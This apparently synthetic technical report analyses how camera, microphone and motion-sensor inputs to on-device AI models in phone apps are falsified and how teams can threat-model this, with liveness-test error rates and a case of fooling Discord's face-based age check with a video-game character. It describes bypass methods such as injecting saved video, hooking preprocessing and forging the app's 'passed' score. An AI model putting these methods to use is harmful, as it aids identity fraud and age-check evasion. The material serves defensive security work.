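# Sensor-level abuse of on-device AI in mobile apps: how camera, microphone and other inputs are falsified, and how to analyse the threat sensor by sensor

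## How a sensor reading reaches a model on a phone

Sensor-level abuse of on-device AI means deliberately falsifying the data that a phone's camera, microphone or other sensor supplies to a machine-learning model on the same phone. An app stores and runs an on-device model on the phone, not on a server. Apps use such models to check that a live customer is in front of the camera, recognise speech, count steps and classify photographs of skin. The app then acts on the model's output, for example by opening an account, carrying out a command or recommending a visit to a doctor. Someone who controls the input can therefore often control what the app does without changing the model.

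An app that runs its model locally keeps private data on the phone, avoids a round trip to a server and works without a network connection. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey ("systematization of knowledge") of attacks and defences for mobile on-device AI, divides such an app into four layers. The input interface layer gathers sensor data and converts it into the format the model requires. The model artifact layer is the file that holds the trained network's structure and weights and specifies the input's shape and the output's meaning. The runtime execution layer loads that file and sends the calculations to the phone's main processor, graphics chip or AI accelerator. The hardware isolation layer determines whether those calculations run in the ordinary environment or inside protected hardware.

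An analysis of falsified sensors has to begin at the sensor itself, earlier than this scheme, which begins where the app asks for data. The sensor path is the whole chain from the physical sensor through the driver, operating system, app and preprocessing to the model's input.

### One camera frame, from light to decision

In a selfie check on an Android phone, light passes through the lens onto an image chip, a grid of light-sensitive cells, each under a red, green or blue filter. The chip outputs a mosaic with one brightness value per cell. An image signal processor turns this mosaic into an ordinary picture, usually in YUV, a format that stores brightness and colour separately. According to Android's source documentation, the same processor also scales and crops the picture, possibly to several sizes at once. All this processing happens before any app receives the picture.

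Android's *Camera*, the platform's documentation for phone makers, sets out the order of the software layers between the chip and the app. The driver operates the hardware. Above it is the hardware abstraction layer (HAL), code from the phone maker that lets Android use one standard set of commands for many different cameras. The camera service, part of the operating system, calls the HAL. The app uses a programming interface named Camera2, which sends messages from the app's process to the camera service's process through Android's Binder mechanism.

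The app sends requests for images down this stack. Each request specifies settings such as resolution, pixel format, lens and flash. Several requests can be in progress at once, and the camera processes them in order of arrival, according to Android's *HAL subsystem*. For each request, the sensor captures one image, which Android returns up the stack to the app as one or more blocks of image data, together with metadata about the capture.

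Android treats the boundary between the camera service and the HAL as a security boundary. The HAL must validate the parameters it receives from the service, so that a malformed request cannot give an attacker access to protected resources. AOSP Books' *Camera2 pipeline*, an unofficial guide to Android's internals, notes that the camera service also enforces permissions. These checks protect the camera from apps and the user from unauthorised apps, but they don't prove to an honest app that the picture it receives came from the lens.

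Preprocessing is the last step of the input interface layer. If the frame measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the model takes a square of 224 by 224, the app crops and shrinks the picture, which leaves 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 255. The app then normalises them, for instance by dividing each by 255, so that 51 becomes 0.2. The resulting array of numbers, a tensor, is the model's entire input. Huang and colleagues write that the later layers work on structured inputs and not on raw sensor buffers.

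The runtime passes the tensor through the network and returns, say, a score of 0.93 for "live face". A threshold that the developer chose, perhaps 0.90, turns this score into a decision, and the app goes on to compare the face with the one on file. In symbols, if *r* is the frame the app receives, *g* the preprocessing, *f* the model and *t* the threshold, then

*x* = *g*(*r*), *s* = *f*(*x*), and the app accepts if *s* ≥ *t*.

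Sound reaches the model in a similar way. A microphone produces a single stream of pressure readings, commonly 16,000 a second for speech. The app cuts the stream into short, overlapping pieces and often measures how much energy each piece holds at each frequency, so the model receives something like a picture of the sound.

Motion data is sparser and much easier for an app to obtain. *ARMOUR US* (Long, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a study of sensor use in 1,448 Android apps, describes the usual route: an app registers with the SensorManager interface, requests a sampling rate, and receives readings as they arrive. Most phones offer preset rates from about 5 to 400 readings a second. Since Android 12, an app that wants more than 200 must declare it, but Android does not ask the user for permission to read the accelerometer or gyroscope at any rate. Two seconds of three-axis motion at 100 readings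 a second comes to 600 numbers, far less data than a camera input. Long and colleagues found that when several apps use the same motion sensor, Android delivers readings to all of them at the highest supported rate that any of them requested. Another, harmless app can therefore cause odd timing that a team might mistake for tampering.

### Why the numbers carry no record of their origin

Nothing in the tensor *x* identifies the camera, the time or the route the numbers took to the model. The model is a fixed calculation on those numbers, so if an attacker replaces today's frame with one saved from yesterday's genuine session, *g* and *f* produce exactly the same score as yesterday, given the same software and hardware.

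A model can learn to recognise some forgeries by their content. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, lists clues such as unnatural blur around the mouth in a synthetic video and an image resolution that the app did not expect. Unedited footage of a real face may contain none of these clues, however it reached the app. Metadata helps only if the attacker has failed to forge that too. The draft states that an app cannot be sure its data came from the trusted capture device, and that controls on the route therefore usually depend on cryptography.

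Such controls often use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated by hardware so that the main operating system cannot read or alter what happens inside it. The TEE is the main example of the hardware isolation layer. Huang and colleagues describe apps that run the whole model in a TEE and others that protect only selected parts of it. Both arrangements can protect the model's weights from theft, but they do not guard against false inputs unless the sensor's data also reaches the TEE by a protected path, because the model performs the same calculation on whatever tensor it receives.

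Attestation is signed evidence about the state of a device, app or sensor, which another party can check. Typically, a secret key in the phone's protected hardware signs a short statement, such as that the phone started with an unmodified operating system. A bank's server, for example, verifies the signature before it trusts other data from the phone. A valid signature shows that the statement came from a holder of the key and has not been changed on the way. Its value depends on what the statement covers, since an unmodified phone passes an operating system check even if the person holding it is wearing a silicone mask.

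### Three places to falsify an input

The mask is a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows or plays something false to a sensor that works normally. The term comes from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by body or behaviour. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines it as a presentation meant to interfere with the biometric system, and covers only attacks on a sensor "that is operating properly". The idea extends beyond faces and fingers to a doctored label held in front of a shopping app or a recording played near a voice assistant.

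In signal injection, the attacker uses sound, light or radio to make the sensor hardware report something that did not happen. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, trace such attacks to imperfections in the sensors or in their connections to the chips that read them. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) uses "signal injection" more broadly, for both "in-band" attacks, which change the physical quantity that the sensor measures, and "out-of-band" attacks, which leave that quantity alone. This report uses the term only for out-of-band attacks. Playing a voice to a microphone through a loudspeaker is in-band, and counts here as a presentation attack.

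The evidence on signal injection into cameras varies greatly with the type of chip. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reviews work in which attackers used electromagnetic interference to insert arbitrary patterns, almost pixel by pixel, into images from CCD chips. On CMOS chips, the type in phone cameras, the usual effect is cruder, most often purple stripes. These can still cause a model to misclassify an image, but they are much less precise than a convincing false face would require. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes a way to detect the interference from shifts in the values of "optically black" pixels, which receive no light and normally serve for calibration. The finished frame that an app receives usually omits those pixels, so the check has to run close to the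 chip, where phone makers can build it but app teams mostly cannot.

Data injection replaces the sensor's data in software or in transit, after capture and before the model uses it. The attacker may substitute a virtual camera for the real one, or may use hooking, which intercepts a program's function calls while it runs and changes what they return. The real camera can be pointed at a blank wall and capture it correctly while the model receives a different image. Controls against data injection are called injection attack detection (IAD), and they detect either the route used to inject the data or signs that the content is false.

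| Entry point | Camera | Microphone | Motion sensor | Is the sensor's own reading correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | A mask or a screen before the lens | A recording from a loudspeaker | A machine that rocks the phone to imitate walking | Yes, of a false scene |
| Signal injection | Radio interference that alters pixel values | Light that the microphone registers as sound | Sound that the gyroscope registers as rotation | No |
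| Data injection | Prepared video in place of the captured frames | An audio file in place of the captured sound | Invented readings in place of the measured ones | Yes, but the model never receives it |

Biometric standards place two of these entry points on a widely used diagram that marks nine numbered points of attack on a biometric system. In the diagram, data capture leads to signal processing, then comparison with a stored reference, then a decision. Point 1 is the presentation attack, at the capture device. Point 2 is data injection, which the European Committee for Standardization's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) defines as replacing the user's original sample with another before feature extraction. Carta (2025), the editor of the European specification and its planned ISO counterpart, labels the other seven in the talk *Injection attack*. An attacker can override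 the signal processor, comparator or decision; modify the extracted features, score or stored reference; or tamper with the database.

The diagram fits a phone app closely, but not exactly. Huang and colleagues cite an attack by Sang and colleagues that altered the resizing, rotation or colour normalisation code inside Android apps. This changes the model's input after capture, but on the diagram it looks more like overriding the signal processor than like point 2.

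Signal injection has no numbered attack point. The presentation-attack standards assume that the sensor is working properly, and the injection documents cover samples replaced after capture. An app could therefore pass tests at points 1 and 2 even if nobody had tested its sensors with deliberate interference, so a team concerned about signal injection has to add it to its own analysis.

### Falsifying a sensor is different from spying with one

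Much of the research on phone sensors concerns a separate problem, the use of accurate readings to learn something private. Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Your Camera Can Hear You*. Phones use a gyroscope to steady the camera image, and many attach its readings to the metadata of each frame. Speech played through the phone's loudspeaker vibrates the casing, and the gyroscope picks up the vibration. Of 50 Android phones, 37 exposed these readings to an app with only camera permission, and 26 did so faster than Android's default limit of 200 a second. On the six phones with the highest rates, a speech recogniser trained entirely on simulated vibrations got 52.1% of words right on average. Limiting the readings to 200 a second cut that to 2.3%.

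Here the gyroscope worked correctly and nobody deceived a model. The victim lost confidentiality, and the remedy is to restrict who receives the data. Falsification damages integrity instead. An app may be fully entitled to its data and still act on false readings, which a stricter permission prompt does not prevent.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the sensor. The standards use the wider term presentation attack detection (PAD). ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) defines the error rates that vendors and laboratories quote for PAD.

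The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. If testers present one kind of paper mask 100 times and the detector accepts it 8 times, the APCER for that mask is 8%. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the detector flags as attacks. If it flags 6 of 200 genuine attempts, the BPCER is 3%. Moving the threshold *t* usually improves one rate and worsens the other, so a vendor's APCER means little without the BPCER at the same threshold.

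The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) applies to the complete system, which must also match the face to the person on file. Suppose that, of the 8 masks that got past the detector, the matcher rejected 3 as poor likenesses. The system then accepted 5 of 100 attacks, so its IAPAR is 5%. IAPAR is the closest measure of a bank's exposure to losses from these attacks, while APCER measures only how often the detector misses an attack.

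The standard counts attack errors separately for each "species" of attack instrument, a class of fakes that share a production method. In an example from ISO/IEC, testers try ten species against two systems, 100 times each. System 1 stops nine species completely but misses every presentation of the tenth, so its APCER for that species is 100%. System 2 misses 15% of the presentations of each species. An attacker who discovers the tenth species can defeat System 1 every time, so System 2 is the safer choice unless something else keeps that species out of attackers' hands. A vendor's average over all species would make System 1 look better, because it detects 90% of all the attacks and System 2 detects 85%.

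## Setting up a threat analysis, one sensor at a time

A threat analysis is a written list of the ways someone could make a system fail, with a decision about each. For falsified sensors, each entry should cover one sensor serving one feature, one attacker and one entry point. For example, a bank's app might use the camera for two features. When a new customer opens an account, an on-device model checks that the selfie shows a living person. Another model reads the payee and the amount from a photograph of a paper bill. Images for both features reach the app through the same phone and software, but the features face different attackers and need different controls.

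### The procedure

1. List every AI feature and the decision it drives. "Face check" is too vague. "The bank opens an account in this name if the score is at least 0.90" tells the team what an attacker stands to gain. A photo filter can usually drop out here, because nobody profits from fooling it.

2. List the sensors behind each feature, including the less obvious ones. A selfie check may also read the motion sensors to confirm that a hand is holding the phone, and a wireless headset may replace the built-in microphone. Sikder, Petracca and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Sensor-Based Threats and Attacks to Smart Devices and Applications*, a review of 89 threats, use the term "transitive access" for an attack that reaches one device through another connected to it.

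3. Draw the sensor path and mark who controls each stage. The drawing should begin with the scene in front of the sensor and end with the decision, which may happen on a server. Each stage needs two names: who built it, and who could change it while it runs. The bank's developers wrote the code that shrinks the selfie, but a customer with full control of the phone can alter that code. The advice on mock attacks in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is similar: diagram the components, the data flows and the trust boundaries, where data passes from one party's control to another's.

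4. Name the attackers by their position and their aim. The usual candidates are the person holding the phone, someone close enough to change what the sensor picks up, someone whose code already runs on the phone, and someone far away who sends the victim a doctored bill or a modified app.

5. Go through the three entry points for each sensor: presentation attack, signal injection and data injection. Two sensors, two attackers and three entry points give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 candidate records for a single feature. The team can dismiss many of them in a line, but should keep the line, because the reason may stop being true when the feature changes.

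6. Record the consequence and the difficulty. The consequence includes scale: MITRE notes that an attacker can verify an attack once and then use it against many devices running copies of the same model. For difficulty, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, want any security claim to state the attacker's budget, meaning the number of queries, the time, the equipment and the number of captured devices. "One modified phone, one prepared video, ten tries" is more informative than "medium", even if the team later converts it to a number.

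7. Assign a control and an owner. The owner has to be someone who can change the stage in question. Where only the phone maker could do that, as with most defences against signal injection, the owner is whoever in the company can redesign the feature or accept the loss.

8. Write down what risk remains, in terms specific enough for a tester to check. Oesch and colleagues do this in general form, pairing each defence with its limitation. Attestation and monitoring, for example, give evidence that a device is in an approved state but "cannot cover untested inputs or guarantee future behavior".

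The result is a set of threat records with eight fields each. Here is one for the selfie check.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The physical source, built in or attached | Front camera |
| Feature | The AI feature and its decision | Selfie check; the bank opens an account |
| Attacker | Position and aim | The phone's holder, posing as someone else |
| Entry point | One of the three | Data injection |
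| Consequence | Who loses what, and how often | The bank lends to an impostor and the person impersonated is pursued for the debt; the attacker can repeat it with other names |
| Difficulty | The attacker's budget | One phone under the attacker's control, video of the victim's face, several tries |
| Control | The control and its owner | Attestation of phone and app, verified on the bank's server; mobile security lead |
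| Remaining risk | What still gets through | Injection by a route that the attestation does not cover |

A silicone mask would need its own record, even though the sensor, feature and attacker are the same. Attestation does not protect against a mask, so the control, the owner and the remaining risk all change.

### Is the phone's user the victim or the attacker?

The choice of attacker in step 4 affects the result more than any other choice, and it underlies a disagreement about whether input attacks are worth worrying about. In their survey, Huang and colleagues divide attackers on mobile AI into three types. An input-level attacker controls the data the app receives but doesn't touch the model or the environment it runs in. A model-level attacker steals or alters the model file. An execution-level attacker observes or interferes with the model as it runs. They consider the input-level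 attacker the least convincing of the three because end users normally control the inputs, which makes attacker control "a strong and less practical assumption".

For the bill reader, the argument is largely right. A fraudster who wants to print a bill that the customer reads one way and the model another can extract the model from a copy of the app and compute a suitable pattern. Such methods do work, and Huang and colleagues cite one that succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted publicly available models. But the pattern still has to work when a stranger photographs it, at an angle and in light that the fraudster doesn't choose, and the customer may notice something odd. To replace the image inside the phone, the fraudster would first have to get malicious code onto it. Having a copy of the model is therefore far from enough to control a customer's payment.

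"Users govern the inputs" covers both when a sensor records and what it picks up, and a user may control only the first. For example, a user decides when the microphone listens but not who else is talking in the room. Sikder and colleagues point out that the systems that manage sensors on smart devices cannot verify that an input is valid, so an attacker can manipulate the light, sound or magnetic field around the device. The survey's doubt is strongest for data injection into a victim's phone and weaker for presentation attacks in places that an attacker can reach.

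In a selfie check, an age check, or an app that workers use to clock in by face and location, the person holding the phone may want the wrong answer. That person chooses the phone, the room and the moment, can rehearse in private, and has no other user to hide the attack from. The survey assumes that users control the inputs, and here that control makes the attack easier.

Huang and colleagues already allow for such a person elsewhere in their ranking. They call model-level attackers practical because these can work from "an attacker-controlled installation", and execution-level attackers practical when they run the app on their own devices. Anyone with such an installation also controls its camera feed. The low rating for input attacks makes sense only if the attack must hit somebody else's phone, which an attack on an identity check doesn't need to do. In *ATLAS*, *Camera hijack attack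 on facial recognition system* describes criminals who passed a tax system's face check in a victim's name. MITRE has also published a similar attack on a mobile identity check, staged by iProov (2025), a seller of face verification.

In most cases, the team can tell whether the person holding the phone is a possible attacker or the victim by asking who relies on the decision and whether the holder would gain from a false one. If a bank, an employer or a regulator relies on it and the holder would gain, the team should treat the holder as a possible attacker. If the holder relies on it, the holder is the victim. "User" is a poor word here, because in an impersonation the person whose face the attacker uses may never touch the phone.

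The bank's two features come out as follows.

| | Selfie check | Bill reader |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's holder is | The attacker | The victim |
| The attacker controls | The scene, the phone and possibly the app | The paper |
| Main entry points | Presentation attack and data injection | Presentation attack |
| Rehearsal | On the same phone, as often as the bank allows | On a copy of the app, without knowing the customer's lighting or angle |
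| A control that helps | Attestation that the bank's server verifies, plus a liveness check | Showing the payee to the customer and comparing the name with the account |
| A control that achieves little | A warning on the screen | Attestation of the operating system |

The last two rows matter most for the budget. A confirmation screen works for the bill because the customer wants the payment to go to the right place and will help catch a mistake, but it won't stop an impostor, who will tap "confirm". Attestation can expose an impostor's modified phone, but it won't catch a fraudulent bill photographed by a customer, whose phone is unmodified.

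The same split applies to the other sensors. An insurer that rewards 10,000 steps a day gives customers a reason to falsify the motion readings, while someone wearing a fall alarm needs those readings to be right. Some features need both records, such as face unlock in a payment app. The owner is the victim if a thief has the phone, but may also hand it to a friend and later deny having approved a payment.

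If the phone's holder is the attacker, the model, its score and the threshold are all on the attacker's phone, which an analysis limited to sensors can miss. If the app sends the bank only the message "passed", the attacker may find it easier to forge that message, or to change a score of 0.12 to 0.97, than to falsify a face. A better liveness check adds little until the team closes that route. The team could send the image to the bank's server for a second check, but this gives up some of the privacy and offline use that made an on-device model attractive. It could also attest the app as well as the phone, but this helps only as far as the attestation covers the code that produces and reports the score.

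Some cheating does not involve falsifying a sensor. For example, an adult can take an age check for a 14-year-old by showing their own face to a working camera. Detectors for masks and injected video cannot catch this, so the analysis should list it as a remaining risk or address it by redesigning the feature.

### What the published schemes contribute

No published scheme that covers AI on devices supplies records of this kind ready-made, but several offer useful parts.

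Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory define four attacker profiles by access. A1 can choose inputs, including what a sensor senses, and see the outputs. A2 controls an app, operating system or driver outside the protected part of the device. A3 has captured a device and can read its storage, use its debugging connections and measure its power use. A4 has a laboratory and can open up the chips. A mask is an A1 attack, and most data injection is A2. The paper notes that the profiles are not a strict ranking, since holding a device does not by itself give control of its TEE. But an impostor using their own phone has A1 access, often A2 access, and physical possession of the device. A team that begins at A1 and works upwards until the attacker seems unrealistic may therefore stop too early.

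Oesch and colleagues' list of defences needs more care than their list of attackers, because they mark only one of the eight defences as relevant to A1. That defence ties a model to the hardware of a particular device so that a copy does not run correctly elsewhere, which hinders theft but doesn't help the model recognise a mask. The four families of defence that Huang and colleagues identify (obfuscation, authorisation, TEEs and watermarking) also mainly protect the model, so an app that used every defence on both lists could still accept a false face.

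The scheme closest to a ready-made threat register is *AI security threat model* (Tkachenko, 2025), from Promon, which sells app protection software. It gives each threat a description, its consequences, the object under attack, the property it violates (such as confidentiality or integrity) and the people responsible for dealing with it. It counts 49 threats: 16 to the device, 10 to the model, 14 to the application and 9 to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The field for responsible people is worth copying, although Tkachenko often names two teams, and responsibility is harder to overlook when a threat has a single owner.

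None of the 49 titles mentions a camera, a microphone or any other sensor. The nearest entries concern adversarial attacks, the interception or substitution of requests to a model, and the disabling of input filters. Tkachenko ranks the threats by how well Promon's current products address them. Substituted requests and disabled filters are among the 14 threats rated "high relevance", but adversarial attacks are not. A bank that mistook this for a ranking of danger would put the threats Promon can address above those it can't. The ranking is useful for deciding what to buy from Promon, but the team should leave it out of the consequence and difficulty fields.

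Sikder and colleagues rate threats on seven scales: attack method, device access, complexity, required privilege, user interaction, impact and success rate. Device access and user interaction apply well to phones. Others fit falsified inputs badly, perhaps because so much of the survey concerns spying. They rate an attack as complex if it uses more than one sensor, so an attack with an expensive silicone mask would count as simple. They rate the required privilege as high if the sensor needs a permission, though someone who holds a mask in front of a camera needs none. They also rate a success rate below 70% as low, but an impostor with a 30% chance per try has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting through at least once in five independent tries.

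*Security threat analysis for artificial intelligence of things on devices* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, sets out hardware, system, data, network and application layers that are useful for the drawing in step 3. Sensors belong to the hardware layer, while data capture and preprocessing belong to the data layer, so a team using the scheme has to consider them separately. ITU gives the example of a strong magnetic field that distorts a current sensor in an electricity grid and leads a model to order a false power cut. It says ordinary connected devices need to guard only against data tampering, whereas AI devices also face errors caused by the physical environment. The warning about physical surroundings applies to phones too, but the contrast is too sharp, because ordinary devices can also be misled physically, for example by pointing a hair dryer at a simple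 thermostat.

*ATLAS* deals with sensor input more directly. Its entry on "Physical Environment Access" covers attackers who influence a model at the place where its data originates. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* lists, for example, patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and light bulbs that degrade the sensor itself. MITRE recommends deepfake detection for untrusted data, especially in biometric checks, but this would miss genuine footage that an attacker had saved and injected. The team still has to work out which *ATLAS* techniques apply to each sensor in each feature.

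OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, approaches the problem from the app's side. According to Open Security Architecture's *OWASP Mobile Application Security Verification Standard v2.1*, the standard has 24 requirements in eight groups: storage, cryptography, authentication, network communication, platform interaction, code quality, resilience and privacy. None of these groups is dedicated to sensor input. OWASP does list several related weaknesses, including apps that lack device attestation and apps that fail to detect a debugger, an emulator (software that imitates a phone) or a rooted phone (one whose holder has removed the operating system's restrictions). These weaknesses matter for data injection because they concern the environment in which someone might replace a frame, but fixing them would not help an app tell whether the face in a genuine frame is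 real.

OWASP's mobile testing guide is changing quickly, so a team should consult the current edition. NowSecure (2026), which contributes to the guide and also sells testing, reports 271 new components in the version released in June 2026. Google's advice to app developers, *Mitigate AI risks in your app* (Android Developers), draws on a separate OWASP list for generative AI. Its warnings about prompt injection, in which crafted input overrides a model's instructions, and about leaks of sensitive information suit a chatbot better than a liveness check. A team can follow both sets of OWASP guidance carefully without checking whether its camera images are genuine.

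### Where analyses go wrong

The most common shortcut is a single row for "the camera". In the bank's app, that row would have to name one attacker and one control for both selfies and bills. If the team chose attestation with the selfie in mind, customers would still be exposed to doctored bills. A confirmation screen would help with the bills but wouldn't stop an impostor. The row would look complete either way, so a reviewer who saw only the finished list would have no reason to question it.

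Another mistake is to record Android's camera permission prompt as the control against falsified video. The prompt only restricts which apps can read the camera, and an attacker who injects video into the bank's app exploits a permission that the app already has. If the attacker is the person using the phone, they can also grant the permission themselves.

Preprocessing is often missing from the drawing, because developers think of it as part of the model and security staff think of it as part of the app. Huang and colleagues treat its manipulation as a separate class of attack, one that can make a model slower and less accurate without changing the model file. Even a tiny change to the code can do damage. If the code divides colour values by 255 twice instead of once, a value of 51 reaches the model as about 0.0008, and the whole picture is almost black. A check of the model file would find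 nothing wrong. Oesch and colleagues therefore want each device to have an approved manifest that describes the model, its preprocessing and the software that runs it. They also warn that a checksum proves little if an untrusted app reports it.

How much this threat matters again depends on whose phone it is. To alter the preprocessing on a victim's phone, an attacker would usually have to get the victim to install a repackaged copy of the app, which Huang and colleagues reasonably consider hard to do unnoticed. Attackers can freely install such a copy on their own phones.

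Teams also tend to rate an attack by its novelty. Research papers favour new methods, and a pixel pattern optimised against a stolen model makes a better demonstration than a replayed video. The maturity labels that MITRE gives to techniques in *ATLAS* help correct this bias. White-box optimisation, in which the attacker uses full access to the model to compute the best possible adversarial example, is labelled "Demonstrated". Manual modification, in which the attacker changes the input by trial and error until something works, has the higher label "Realized", although MITRE describes the white-box method as the most effective against its target. The difficulty field should describe the easiest method that would work for the attacker in that record. If an impostor can pass the selfie check with a saved video, the rating should be based on that method, because the impostor has no reason to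 compute an adversarial example.

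## What is put in front of the camera: false faces, crafted patterns and written instructions

An attacker can deceive a model through a camera that works perfectly by changing what is in front of it. The attacker may hold up a false face or a forged document, print a pattern computed to make one particular model go wrong, or write instructions for a model that can read text. In these attacks, the attacker does not interfere with the camera itself, for example by using sound to disturb its image stabilisation, or with the software that processes its images, for example by altering the preprocessing.

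### What a liveness check measures

Face matching gives limited protection against a good copy of a face, because the copy resembles the person on file. Raha and Chae (2025), in *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, cite an experiment in which three face recognition networks matched custom silicone masks to the people they portrayed at rates between 22.6% and 57.9%. An app therefore has to rely mainly on its liveness check to stop such a mask.

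The ISO/IEC standard on presentation attacks divides liveness checks into those that set the user no challenge, those that provoke an involuntary response and those that ask for a voluntary one, according to a summary by CITeR (2025), a research centre for identification technology. Vendors call the first group "passive" and generally call the others "active". The standard doesn't define "active", so a buyer should ask what the product makes the user do.

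A passive check looks for traces of copying in an ordinary picture or short clip. Paper has a printed texture and reflects light differently from skin. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's grid and produce wavy bands. The edges of a photograph or tablet also appear in the frame, so Raha and Chae trained a small network on faces cropped with some background left in. On their own recordings of prints, screens and paper masks, the network's APCER and BPCER averaged 2.7%.

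That result was obtained under familiar conditions. The test images came from ten people, all recorded indoors in normal light with one model of tablet on a tripod. The network also shrinks each face to 32 by 32 pixels, too few to keep much of a print's fine texture. It probably depends heavily on the background, which would not help it detect a mask worn in an ordinary room.

Passive checks often become much less accurate when the camera, the lighting or the type of fake changes. Raha and Chae's review describes a 2018 network by Liu and colleagues that estimated the face's depth from its appearance and looked for a pulse, which shows up in video as a tiny, regular change in skin colour. The network's average error was 27.6% and 28.4% on two image collections it had not trained on, where guessing would give 50%. Another network in the review had errors of 8.28% and 14.14% in tests of this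 kind. Looking for a pulse makes sense because a printed photograph has none, but movement or video compression can hide it, and a good recording of a living person may contain it.

A voluntary challenge tests whether the face responds correctly and on time to a request, such as to blink, smile or say random words. The challenge is stronger when the request is harder to predict. If an app picks a sequence of three actions from a list of four, with repeats allowed, there are 4³ = 64 possible sequences, and a recording made in advance will fit only one. If the app always asks for the same action, one recording is enough. Randomness gives much less protection against a face that the attacker can control live, because the attacker sees the request as soon as an honest user would.

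In an involuntary challenge, the app might flash random colours on the phone's screen and check that the reflections on the face match. CITeR also mentions the change in a pupil's size after a random stimulus. The user doesn't have to do anything, and a recording made earlier will show the wrong colours. But bright daylight can overpower the flashes, and a solid mask also reflects coloured light.

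Depth-based checks measure the shape of the scene. Some phones project infrared dots onto the face and calculate the distance to each part of it from how the dots shift. A photograph or screen measures as flat, however lifelike the picture. According to CITeR, the iPhone X also randomises the order in which it takes 2D images and depth maps, to counter both physical and digital fakes.

Depth checks are less useful against masks, because a mask has depth too. In an experiment on three-dimensional masks that Raha and Chae review, the average error was 0.95% with colour images and 1.27% with depth images, so measuring shape gave no advantage. Many phones also have no depth sensor on the front. An app on such a phone can use a model to estimate depth from a normal picture, as Liu and colleagues' network did, but that estimate can be wrong for the same reasons as any other conclusion drawn from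 the picture. A vendor that advertises "3D liveness" should say whether its product measures depth with a sensor or estimates it from a picture.

### The game character that passed an age check

In July 2025, the United Kingdom began enforcing age checks for adult content under its Online Safety Act. Within days, a user of the social network X reported passing the face scan on the chat service Discord with the main character of the video game *Death Stranding*. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* confirms this first-hand, as its journalists tried the method and succeeded in about thirty seconds. Gizmodo's *‘Death Stranding’ Is Helping UK Users Bypass Age Verification Laws* adds that Tom Warren of The Verge also succeeded, by pointing a phone's camera at the game on a monitor.

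The scan came from k-ID and included a voluntary challenge to open and close the mouth. Players can change the character's expression in the game, so the character could do this. PC Gamer's impression was that the request would stop a printed picture of a game character, such as a magazine cover. The check seems to have told moving faces from still ones without being able to tell whether a moving face was a person or a picture on a screen.

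As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, this model ran on the device. *Age Verification Using Facial Scans* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Discord's April 2025 statement, made three months before the incident, that its vendor's face scan "operates on-device". Warren also got past Persona's check on Reddit, but not Yoti's on Bluesky. The news reports don't establish where those two models ran, so the difference isn't evidence for or against on-device checks.

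An age check is also easier to fool than a bank's selfie check because it has no face on file to compare with. Any face that looks adult will do, including one that belongs to no real person. A few successful attempts by journalists show that the attack was possible in July 2025, but not how often it succeeds, and k-ID may have changed its software since.

Discord still uses on-device face scans to estimate age, but less often. According to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, any partner that estimates age from faces must do so entirely on the device, and Discord receives only the user's age group. This is good for privacy, but it means neither Discord nor the vendor has an image to examine if a scan looks suspicious. McConvey (2026), in *Discord launches age-adaptive design, says 90% of users won’t need active checks*, reports that since September Discord has relied mainly on account signals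 and used k-ID's checks for the minority whose age it still needs to confirm. These signals include the account's age and whether it has a payment method, which an attacker can't change by showing the camera a face on a monitor.

### How often liveness checks fail

The best recent evidence on error rates comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a test of commercial products that the US Department of Homeland Security ran in 2025, with results published in 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers the liveness tests, in which the department's Maryland laboratory assessed six active and 12 passive systems under code names. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* confirms that all the testing used ordinary phones.

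Volunteers used the active systems from start to finish, so the results include how long each person took and how satisfied they were. The passive systems processed samples the laboratory had already collected. Each measure had a minimum threshold and a more demanding goal.

Of the 12 passive systems, eight reached at least the threshold for BPCER, the share of genuine attempts wrongly flagged. Only one reached the threshold for APCER, the share of attacks wrongly accepted, and only two others came close. Three of the six active systems reached at least the APCER threshold. The pattern suggests that most passive vendors had set their products to avoid annoying customers, at the expense of catching fakes. These were three of the better results:

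| System | Type | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine attempts flagged (BPCER) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P 9, from Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds of processing |
| PAD-A 5, from Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds for the whole check |
| PAD-A 2 | Active | 0% | About 6% | Met the goal |

Among 10,000 honest applicants, PAD-A 2 would flag about 600 and PAD-P 9 fewer than 50. PAD-A 2 otherwise looks best, so a bank that can send those 600 people to a branch might still prefer it, though an app with no other way to check them might not. The times in the last column are not comparable, because the 2.3-second figure excludes the time needed to take the picture.

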